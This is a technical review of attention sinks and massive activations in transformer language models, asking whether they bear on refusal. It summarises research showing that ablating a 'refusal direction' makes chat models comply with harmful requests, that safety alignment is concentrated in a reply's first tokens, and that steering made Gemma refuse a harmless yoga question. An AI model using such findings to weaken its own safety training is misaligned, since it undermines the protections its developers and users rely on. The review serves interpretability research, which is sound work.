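# Whether attention sinks and outlier activations carry safety-relevant information in language models

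## Attention, hidden states and refusal: what the question means

Attention sinks and massive activations are two patterns found inside transformer language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots. An attention sink is a token, most often the first in the text, that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. A massive activation is a number in a token's internal state that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Both usually occur at the same few tokens. Refusal is when a chat model declines a harmful request. Developers train this behaviour into the model after it has learned to predict text.

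Whether sinks and massive activations have anything to do with refusal is partly a practical matter. Engineers who quantize a model (store its numbers with fewer bits), prune it or trim its memory of earlier tokens have to work around these extreme values, and the resulting model may refuse less often. The two could be related, but researchers have mostly studied extreme values and refusal separately. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of sinks. Its practical advice on safety is one short paragraph that covers backdoor triggers, hallucination attacks and adversarial noise, but not refusal.

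### How a transformer moves information

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every input. The model turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. Its content at a given layer is that token's hidden state, and each number in the hidden state is an activation.

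Before either block processes a hidden state, RMSNorm rescales it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length and multiplies the result by the square root of the number of coordinates, which preserves the vector's direction but not its original length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in Meta's Llama models, which strongly influenced other open models such as Qwen and Mistral. The rescaling matters for sinks because if a single coordinate is enormous, the division shrinks all the others to nearly zero.

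Attention blocks consist of heads that work in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers. Within a head, learned matrices turn each token's normalised state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. A causal mask hides later tokens, so the head takes the dot product of the current token's query with only its own key and those of earlier tokens, which gives one score per token. The softmax function then raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted accordingly.

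A token with a high score and a small value shrinks an attention head's output. Suppose a head at the third token of a text gives the first, second and third tokens scores of 4, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the tokens' values are (0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), the output is about (0.19, 0.05). The first two tokens each contribute about half of the 0.19, because the first has a much larger weight but a much smaller value. Without the first token, the other two weights would rise to 0.73 and 0.27, since softmax weights always sum to 1, and the output would be (1.46, 0.81).

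When a model writes a reply, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Earlier tokens affect each new token only through this cache.

### Sinks and massive activations

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, where they found that models broke down once the first few tokens dropped out of the KV cache. They argue that because softmax makes attention weights sum to one even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant to the current token, the surplus goes to the first tokens, which every later token can attend to. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace the pattern back to 2019, when Vig and Belinkov described "null attention" and Clark and colleagues saw something similar in the older model BERT.

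Attention sinks are common. Barbero and colleagues found that, in the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. The share was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

Su and colleagues' definition of a sink requires that it carry little information. This is awkward for questions about safety because it assumes something we would rather measure. It seems better to count as a sink any token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, and to leave open what information it carries. Sinks can also form after the first token, at full stops, line breaks and the template tokens that mark turns in a chat. Unlike the first token, these later sinks follow other text and can take in information from it.

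Massive activations were first described a few months after sinks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. The largest in Llama 2 7B reached 2,622, against a median of 0.2. Mixtral 8x7B had one at 7,100, and some in Llama 2 70B exceeded 15,000. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at one layer of Llama 2 7B, and at most four of them are massive. These always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

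Massive activations barely vary with the input. Over 100 texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37% and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting them to their averages had almost no effect, so the model seems to rely on their presence but not on their variation between texts.

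Massive activations are one of several kinds of outlier. Engineers use the broader term "outlier channels" for coordinates whose range is far wider than that of the others, whether at one token or at many. Llama 2 7B has ten coordinates that are large across many tokens, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found that none of them has massive activations. Applying a result about one kind to the other therefore requires further evidence. Sinks are not strictly tied to massive activations either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with altered normalisation that kept their sinks but lost most of the extreme values.

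### The refusal direction

Work on refusal has centred on directions in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They looked at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. For each of these tokens, at each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the harmful prompts, did the same for the harmless ones, and subtracted:

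*refusal direction = mean state on harmful prompts − mean state on harmless prompts*

This method, known as difference-in-means, yields one candidate for every combination of layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal with the least effect on other behaviour.

Adding the chosen vector to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Removing the hidden states' component along the vector's direction made the models refuse fewer harmful requests and barely changed their scores on most general benchmarks.

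The direction came from tokens at the end of the prompt, where a hidden state can depend on what the user asked. But the interventions covered all positions, including the first token, so they do not show at which positions the direction has its effect.

A single direction can be used to control refusal, but it is not the whole mechanism. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found multi-dimensional cones of directions, any of which controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals as well as requests that lack information or exceed the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.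 Yet steering along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused.

### Early in the context, early in the reply

"Early" can mean early in the context or early in the reply. A chat model's input starts with the BOS token and some template markers, often followed by a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The user's request and the markers that open the model's turn come next, followed by the reply. With a system prompt of 300 tokens and a request of 40, the "I" that begins the reply "I cannot help with that" is at around position 350 in the context.

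In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful instructions and found that it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When they began the replies of the base model, which has no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also compared the two models' next-token probabilities along harmful answers and found by far the largest differences at the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment, and it helps explain why a reply that doesn't refuse in its opening words so often goes on to comply.

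Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found even more uniform refusals in the same chat model. On 50 harmful queries, all its recorded refusals began with "I", and 96% with "I cannot fulfill". Different training can reduce the shallowness, however. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), at reply positions 20 to 100, training in a staged order suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard preference-training method did.

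None of this is evidence about the first token of the context. The opening words of a refusal come from hidden states at the end of the prompt, which can draw on everything before them. A model could be shallowly aligned whether it has sinks at the first token, sinks elsewhere or no sinks. Tampering with the opening of the reply doesn't change the first token's hidden state, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting it.

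The system prompt is a different case because, although it comes early in the context, it consists of ordinary words whose meaning the model uses. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from Llama 2 had much less effect with the default system prompt, which explicitly instructs the model to avoid harmful content. Text near the start can clearly influence safety. The open question is whether the near-meaningless token before that text does too.

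### What a sink could do for refusal

Sinks may store request-specific safety information. The state of the sink token would then differ between a harmful and a harmless request, and later tokens would pick up the difference through attention. A BOS token in first position cannot carry such information because it attends only to itself, but later sinks could because they can also attend to earlier tokens. *Attention Sinks* (2025), which proposes a "catch, tag, release" mechanism, showed that in one head the tokens attending to the same sink had similar outputs, as if the sink had tagged them, and that the grouping persisted in deeper layers. This makes it credible that later sinks pass on some information, though not necessarily about harm. The direct test would be to swap a sink's state between two prompts and see whether refusal changes with it.

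Alternatively, sinks might supply a constant bias that refusal depends on. In the calculation above, the first token contributed about 0.09 to the output. A BOS token would contribute the same value vector for every prompt, scaled only by the attention it received. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes the first token's keys as acting like biases and finds that its values are small. This fits the experiment in which Llama 2 performed as well with average values as with the real ones. This fixed contribution was present during safety training, so removing it could well disrupt refusal, but it would probably disrupt much else too. Calling the bias specifically relevant to safety would require evidence that removing it harms refusal more than it harms arithmetic or grammar.

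The remaining possibility is that sinks regulate how much safety information other tokens pass on. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks exist to limit mixing between tokens. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' states without the BOS token. They also describe a head that responds strongly to a preceding apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token, whose value is so small that the head adds almost nothing. A head that carries information about harm could be switched on and off in the same way. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a related hypothesis, that the heads that learn harmful behaviour during fine-tuning are those that attend to the sink more on harmful answers than on refusals.

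If regulation is the right account, the information is still outside the sink. A BOS token's key is the same for every request, so any difference in the attention it receives must come from the attending token's query and the competing keys. The amount of attention going to a sink could therefore be an excellent indicator of harm even if the sink itself contains no information about it.

Extreme values can also distort measurements and compression, even if sinks play no role in refusal. A few huge coordinates can dominate an average or a similarity score. Rounding is worse, because if a single 8-bit scale must cover values up to 2,622, its steps are about 21 apart, and an ordinary activation of 0.2 becomes zero, as does nearly every other number in the hidden state. Practical quantization methods avoid errors this large, but milder rounding errors could still weaken refusal and any other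 behaviour that depends on small differences between activations.

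## How the first token gets its massive activations and becomes a sink

In most current models, the first token starts with ordinary values, and an early feed-forward block then writes a few extremely large ones into its hidden state. Many attention heads in later layers direct most of their attention to that token. Researchers have traced this process to individual weights. The details matter for refusal because they determine how much of a sink's content later layers can read and what else breaks when someone removes the extreme values.

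### Where the extreme values enter and leave

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the largest activations through several Llama and Qwen models. The values jump at one or two early blocks, stay nearly level through the middle of the network and fall back near the end. Since blocks only add to the residual stream, a value of 2,000 remains until a later block adds about −2,000 to the same coordinate. The blocks in between add amounts roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

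In the table below, each layer has two blocks, an odd-numbered attention block and an even-numbered feed-forward block, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of the second layer. Every entry point is a feed-forward block.

| Model | Blocks in total | Extreme values enter at | Extreme values leave at | Vocabulary that triggers them in first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 | 99.65% |
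| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 | 99.65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 | 99.93% |

For the last column, Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried the tokens of each model's vocabulary in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so in other positions. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly moved from their starting values. The token's position, rather than its meaning, therefore triggers the process.

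### How the network recognises the first position

Llama models have no explicit marker of absolute position, but the causal mask gives the early layers a way to distinguish the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so every head puts a weight of 1 on its own value, and the output of the attention block is a fixed linear function of the token's own state. For every later token, the output can also include values from earlier tokens.

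Mixing leaves a trace, since an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model the values as unit vectors that each have cosine *a* with a common axis. If the attention weights are *p*, the expected squared length of the output is

*a² + (1 − a²) × (sum of p²)*

For the first token, the sum and the result are both 1. A token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions has a sum of 0.1, which gives 0.37 if *a²* is 0.3. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 sixty-four positions in. The drop from the first position to the second is small, so length alone would be a weak marker. But the output's direction is also more consistent at the first position, and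 later blocks can use both length and direction.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that a single feed-forward unit in Llama 2 7B perfectly separates first tokens from the rest after the first attention layer. In a long run of one repeated word, attention averages nearly identical values, so the result approaches what a lone token would produce. After about 1,000 repetitions in Llama 2 7B, or 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the repeated tokens acquired states as large as the first token's and drew attention in the same way, although some words never had this effect. The early layers therefore detect something closer to whether a token has mixed with any others than to whether it comes first. Peng and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a token in the middle of a text became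 a sink when the experimenters stopped it from attending to anything earlier.

Llama 3.1 8B doesn't need a BOS token to turn the first token into a sink, but the sink forms about one layer earlier with one. Peng and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first position more than 30% of its attention. Their averages imply that, with the BOS token, about 37% of heads in the first layer and 99% in the second meet this threshold. Without it, almost no heads meet it in the first two layers, but almost all do in the third, and the two versions are nearly the same from there on. In Mistral 7B, removing the BOS token reduced the share of sink heads across the network from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this drop to training with a sliding attention window, which prevents later tokens in a long text from attending to its start.

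### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

Recognising the first token does not yet explain how a vector of ordinary size yields values in the thousands. That step depends on SwiGLU, the feed-forward design in Llama and many other models. A SwiGLU block has several thousand hidden units. Call the normalised state that enters it *h*. Each unit has two learned vectors, a gate vector *g* and an "up" vector *u*, and computes

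*SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)*

SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. It turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03, so large positive inputs pass almost unchanged and large negative ones nearly vanish. The unit then multiplies its result by a third learned vector, a column of the "down-projection" matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream.

When *g·h* is large and positive, the unit's result is close to *(g·h)(u·h)*. This is a product of two linear functions of the same vector, so it grows with the square of the input. In the units behind massive activations, *g* and *u* also point in nearly the same direction. If both are multiples of one unit-length vector *s*, the output at a given coordinate is

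*output ≈ λ(s·h)²*

where λ combines the lengths of *g* and *u* with the column's entry for that coordinate.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues reach the same formula by summing over all hidden units. If SiLU leaves its inputs roughly unchanged, each output coordinate equals *hᵀSh*, with its own symmetric matrix *S*. Such a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions by factors called eigenvalues. In the coordinates with massive activations, unlike most others, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the rest, and its direction *s* is nearly the same across these coordinates. This explains why the extreme values appear together and in almost fixed proportions.

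RMSNorm adds one more simplification. It gives *h* a length of √*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates (leaving aside a learned scale per coordinate, which one can fold into the next matrix). If θ is the angle between *h* and *s*, then *s·h* equals √*d* cos θ, and

*output ≈ λ·d·cos²θ*

Hidden-state vectors in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 coordinates. A vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with *s*, which gives an output of roughly λ, while a vector with a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024λ. The first token therefore needs only moderately good alignment with *s* to produce an output about a thousand times larger than those of other tokens. The fixed linear map in the preceding attention blocks can produce that alignment for almost any first token. Near the end of the network, blocks with the same structure and the opposite sign cancel this large output.

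### One channel or one layer?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, propose a simpler trigger. They fed random five-token sequences to Llama 3.2 1B and looked at the input to the feed-forward block where massive activations start. In one sequence, coordinate 894 of the first token's input was 8.8, and all its other coordinates were below 2 in magnitude. For the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. They then gave the block random vectors not derived from text. Massive activations appeared at the output when the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in either of the two other coordinates they tried.

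Their mathematical argument is that as a single input coordinate *x* grows, units with a positive gate weight on that coordinate pass the signal and those with a negative weight shut off, so the output approaches *x²* times a fixed mixture of down-projection columns. For coordinate 894, one column accounts for 99.98% of the squared weight in the mixture, and that column already has the shape of a massive activation. Mao and colleagues found such a coordinate in all six models they examined, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, although in half of them it must be strongly negative instead of positive.

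Mao and colleagues object that the quadratic account of Sun, Canziani and colleagues assumes SiLU changes little, which they found approximately true only in Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarity between the gate values before and after SiLU was 0.97 in that model, 0.86 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The objection holds against the derivation that sums over all hidden units, but it weakens the conclusion less, because only a few units produce the extreme values and the similarity score covers thousands of others that hardly matter. In Mao and colleagues' argument, SiLU also passes the important units nearly unchanged, and the result is also a squared term.

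However, a single channel doesn't seem to control everything. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The average was 0.89 without any change. It stayed there for every value down to −2.5, including the near-zero values typical of other tokens, and fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. It could not reach zero because it includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1. So although a large value in this coordinate is enough to set off massive activations, the sink still forms when the value is ordinary. The rest of the first token's state must also contribute, which would fit if the trigger is a direction to which coordinate 894 contributes heavily.

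The evidence on the output end agrees well. Mao and colleagues identified the important columns from the weights, while Yona and colleagues switched off candidate units and checked whether the first token's state shrank. Both groups found units 7890 and 10411 in Llama 2 7B, and units 198 and 2427 in 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 line, although Mao and colleagues studied a version that DeepSeek had trained further.

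Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, give a larger role to the normalisation just before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, RMSNorm treats the first token much like the rest until layer 7, where the process starts. There, its output for the first token is far larger because that token's values are concentrated in coordinates with large learned scales. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying. This is consistent with the gating channel, since a large learned scale is one way for a coordinate to reach 8.8 while the others stay small. The explanation fits Qwen2.5 7B less well, because that model's extreme values enter at two blocks.

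### From an enormous value to a constant key

A huge activation does not attract attention directly, because RMSNorm rescales the hidden state before the next attention block uses it. For example, if a token's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, one at 1,000 and the rest at 1, its length is about 1,002. RMSNorm divides by this length and multiplies by √4,096, which is 64. The coordinate at 1,000 becomes 63.9 and each of the others becomes 0.064. In an ordinary token with every coordinate at 1, the length is 64 and every coordinate stays at 1. The massive activation therefore shrinks the rest of the token's content about sixteenfold.

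It has also made the token nearly identical to any other token with the same massive activation. Suppose another token has 1,000 in the same coordinate and −1 in all the rest. The two tokens differ in 4,095 of 4,096 coordinates, yet their cosine similarity is 0.992. Real models are more extreme. In Llama 2 7B, with an activation of 2,557 and ordinary values around 0.2, the shrinkage is roughly two-hundredfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the similarity between such tokens in that model varied before the block where the extreme values enter and approached 1 right after it.

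The keys of these tokens are therefore also alike. A head computes a key by multiplying the normalised state by a matrix, which adds up the matrix's rows, each weighted by one coordinate of the state. Because only a few coordinates are large, the key is close to a fixed combination of a few rows. In practice, the keys of these tokens occupy only one or two dimensions, while each head in Llama 2 7B has 128.

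A head can then learn queries that align better with this fixed key than with the keys of ordinary tokens. If the sink's score is 6 higher than every other token's, it receives 80% of the attention even with a hundred other tokens present, since *e*⁶ is about 403 and 403/503 is about 80%. Heads whose queries align better with the ordinary keys do not develop a sink, even though they process the same first token. The key's norm contributes little to this. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found that sink tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat have hidden states with much larger norms than those of other tokens, but keys and values with much smaller norms.

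A near-constant first token can still affect refusal by acting as a bias. Shi and colleagues zeroed part of the first token's input to attention from layer 7 onwards, choosing the coordinates with the largest normalisation weights. In a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned for safety, zeroing 70% of the coordinates raised the score on XSTest, which penalises refusals of harmless requests, from 66 to 74. The model's score on SORRY-Bench, where lower scores mean less compliance with harmful requests, fell from 3.2 to 2.7. The same treatment raised the score of a version fine-tuned for mathematics from 20.3% to 22.1% on school-level word problems. The larger change on XSTest suggests that refusal may be more sensitive to this constant than some other behaviours, but the comparison is loose because the models were fine-tuned differently and the tests use different scores.

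### How later tokens become sinks

According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, full stops and line breaks become sinks in Llama 2 7B in much the same way as the first token, which can attend only to itself. Their embeddings align closely with the learned scales of the early RMSNorm layers, so they are unusually large after normalisation. Many early heads at these positions then attend mostly to the token itself, whatever precedes it. Because little information from other tokens is mixed in, the attention output is again close to a fixed linear function of the token's own state, and the same feed-forward block amplifies it.

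This explanation does not hold for every model. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that on ordinary prose Llama 2 7B and the open model OLMo use both the BOS token and the first delimiter as sinks, but Llama 3.1 8B uses only the BOS token. The paper suggests this is because Llama 3.1 trained on far more code, about 2.6 trillion tokens compared with at most 0.16 trillion for Llama 2. Punctuation carries meaning in code, so it is poorly suited to being a token that later layers treat as nearly empty. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that, in the coordinates that hold massive activations, the median magnitude was 0.71 for tokens at phrase and sentence boundaries and 0.73 for content words. A full stop is therefore not automatically a sink, and a study of refusal has to check which tokens are sinks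 in the model it examines.

Some models also produce sinks much deeper in the network. Wong and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-14B processed reasoning texts, the BOS token and the first two chat-template tokens became sinks early and together. Other tokens, such as those at positions 1,120 and 2,768, behaved normally until layer 22, where the feed-forward block turned their hidden states towards the BOS token's direction and greatly increased their norms. These late sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers, and they lasted longer when the block's output was larger. They occurred across the Qwen families, but not in Llama 3.1.

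These tokens are more interesting for safety than the first token because they become sinks later. For about twenty layers they are ordinary tokens and can gather information from the request and the reply so far. Wong and colleagues could already distinguish future sinks from similar uninformative tokens at layer 19, so the preceding text may influence which tokens become sinks. But once a token becomes a sink, normalisation shrinks its content just as it does for the first token.

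### Removing massive activations, and training without them

If this account is right, removing the massive activations should also remove the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested this in Llama 3 8B by deleting the output that the first layer's feed-forward block adds at the BOS token. They left the attention output and all other tokens alone. Normally, 85% to 100% of heads in the layers with sinks give the BOS token at least 30% of their attention. After the deletion, no head in any layer did. The norm of the BOS token's state also stayed within twice that of other tokens, when it would normally grow to at least a hundred times theirs.

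Yona and colleagues place the amplifying units of Llama 3 8B Instruct in the second layer, not the first. Both results could be correct if the first layer's output turns the BOS token towards the direction that the second layer amplifies, because removing that output would then prevent the amplification. In other models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove feed-forward outputs at more than one layer (two in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia 410M), and they acknowledge that sinks sometimes persisted afterwards. In Gemma 7B, by contrast, every token starts with a state that has a very large norm, and the network shrinks all of them except BOS.

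Sun, Canziani and colleagues appear to contradict the Llama result. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the normalisation. The standard design normalises each block's input. "Sandwich" normalisation also normalises the output, which stops any block from adding values in the thousands to the residual stream. One variant restricts the input normalisation to queries and keys. DynamicTanh compresses each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one cannot shrink the others. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a sink head is one that gives some token in the first half of a 64-token text more than 30% of its attention on average.

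| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sinks survived in all three altered designs, and the models predicted text as well as before. This is compatible with the earlier result because a finished model can depend on massive activations even if training can produce sinks without them. In Llama 3 8B, the later query and key matrices were trained with massive activations on the BOS token, and they rely on the constant key that results. The weights cannot adapt when an experimenter removes that key. A model that never had massive activations can learn another way to make the first token's key distinctive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the DynamicTanh model still used the first token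 as its reference point without the extreme magnitudes.

Other training runs also suggest that sinks don't depend on very large activations. Replacing SwiGLU with a single linear layer cut the largest activation to 688 but left 59% of heads with sinks, so the quadratic amplifier is an efficient way to produce massive activations but not the only one. Switching off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275, while the share of sink heads fell to 34%. RMSNorm may explain why larger activations don't produce more sinks. In the earlier example, two tokens with the same activation of 1,000 were already almost identical after normalisation, so a larger activation could make them only slightly more alike. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports similar evidence from work on gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights during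 training. A token that many later tokens attend to collects gradients from all of them. Weakening the gradients that flow through the attention values suppressed massive activations, but the sinks persisted.

These results affect how to test whether massive activations are linked to refusal. Deleting them from a finished chat model also removes most of its sinks and damages its ability to predict text, so a loss of refusals would be hard to interpret. Comparing two models with the same safety training but different normalisation would be cleaner, since both would be competent and only one would have massive activations.

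### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 reaches the same outcome through different components. Unlike Llama, it adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embeddings, so the model's input explicitly encodes which token is first. Its attention heads also add a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. Every attention score therefore includes the dot product of this bias with the key. That term depends only on the token receiving attention, so if a token's key aligns with the bias, its score rises by the same amount for every later token.

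Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that the first token collects this bonus. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector for position one into a vector with extreme values in three coordinates, 138, 378 and 447. Later key matrices map those coordinates onto the query bias. The researchers ran the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code, and measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position:

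| Intervention | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the two position signals after the feed-forward block | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors after the feed-forward block | 0.557 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
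| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The token's position label was decisive, and its identity made almost no difference. Swapping the raw vectors had no effect because later layers respond to the label as processed by the feed-forward block. Zeroing the biases or the three coordinates removed only part of the sink, so other components must also contribute.

None of these parts is essential to sinks in general. Llama has no query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues cite models that develop sinks without feed-forward blocks and others that do so without position encoding. An edit that removes the sink in one model family may therefore have no effect on it in another, so a finding about refusal that relies on such an edit needs to be repeated in each architecture.

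## Why models learn sinks, and what happens without them

A head that sends most of its attention to a token whose value vector is small adds little to the residual stream. Some researchers explain why models learn this by pointing out that most heads have nothing useful to add at most positions, and others by pointing out that information from different tokens would otherwise blend together. Separately, researchers have treated massive activations as fixed biases.

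None of these explanations involves refusal, and sinks form before a model learns to refuse. In the 60-million-parameter models of *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained only to predict text, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. The paper also measured the share of sink heads in base models and their chat versions, using the same 30% threshold. The share was 92.5% in the base version of Llama 2 7B and 92.9% in the chat version, and 99.0% and 98.9% in Llama 3 8B. Mistral 7B changed more, from 97.5% to 88.3%. Refusal training could still come to rely on sinks that already exist.

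### Heads with nothing to add

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head that responds to a specific pattern must still put its attention somewhere when that pattern is absent. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reproduces this in a very small model. Each training sequence starts with a BOS token, and most of the following characters depend only on the character before them. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), however, the next character is the same as the one just before the trigger.

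In a one-layer transformer, the feed-forward block learned to predict the ordinary characters and the single attention head learned to do the copying. The head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and mostly to the BOS token elsewhere. The BOS token had the smallest value vector in the sequence. Switching the head off ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact. In the paper's terms, a head is active where it adds a lot to the residual stream and dormant where it adds little.

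A head can be active on one kind of text and dormant on another. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends to various tokens in code, but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. A head that is dormant on ordinary prose could therefore still matter for harmful requests, and only a test on such requests would show whether it does.

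When a dormant head would only worsen the prediction by drawing on other tokens' values, training raises its score for the BOS token, which reduces the harm. Once the BOS token receives most of the attention, its own value becomes the main source of error, so training shrinks that value. This makes the token an even better place for unneeded attention. In a simplified version of the model with the BOS value held constant, the BOS token's score grows as half the natural logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 1.15 to the score.

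*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* also followed the open model OLMo 7B through training and found the same pattern of rising attention and shrinking values. In the finished model, the researchers appended 128 different tokens to a short prompt and recorded the scores that each gave to the earlier tokens at one layer. The sink's scores varied far less than those of ordinary tokens. In effect, the sink sets a nearly constant threshold, and a head becomes active when another token's score exceeds it.

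*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require attention sinks. In the paper's task, every token except BOS carries random content, and one of them is marked as a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all non-BOS tokens so far. At every other position it must output zero. For any small ε and δ, a one-layer softmax model whose worst-case error is low enough must give the BOS token at least 1 − ε of its attention at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ.

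The proof works by contradiction. If the head gave an ordinary token a substantial share of its attention at a non-trigger position, the output could be near zero only if the value matrix mapped that token's content to almost zero. But the same matrix must pass that content on at the trigger, where the correct average depends on it. The attention must therefore go to the BOS token, which has no content. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a near-total sink only in at least one layer and at one or more non-trigger positions.

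Models don't need a sink when their attention weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructed a model that solves the task perfectly while giving the BOS token no attention. It uses ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't normalise the rest. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports a similar result for models of real text. With sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, only 0.4% of heads had sinks. Dividing these weights by their sum raised the share to 30.2%, with almost no change in how well the model predicted text. At one billion parameters, replacing softmax with unnormalised sigmoid attention cut the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and eliminated massive activations. The loss, which measures prediction error, rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

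### Limiting how far information spreads

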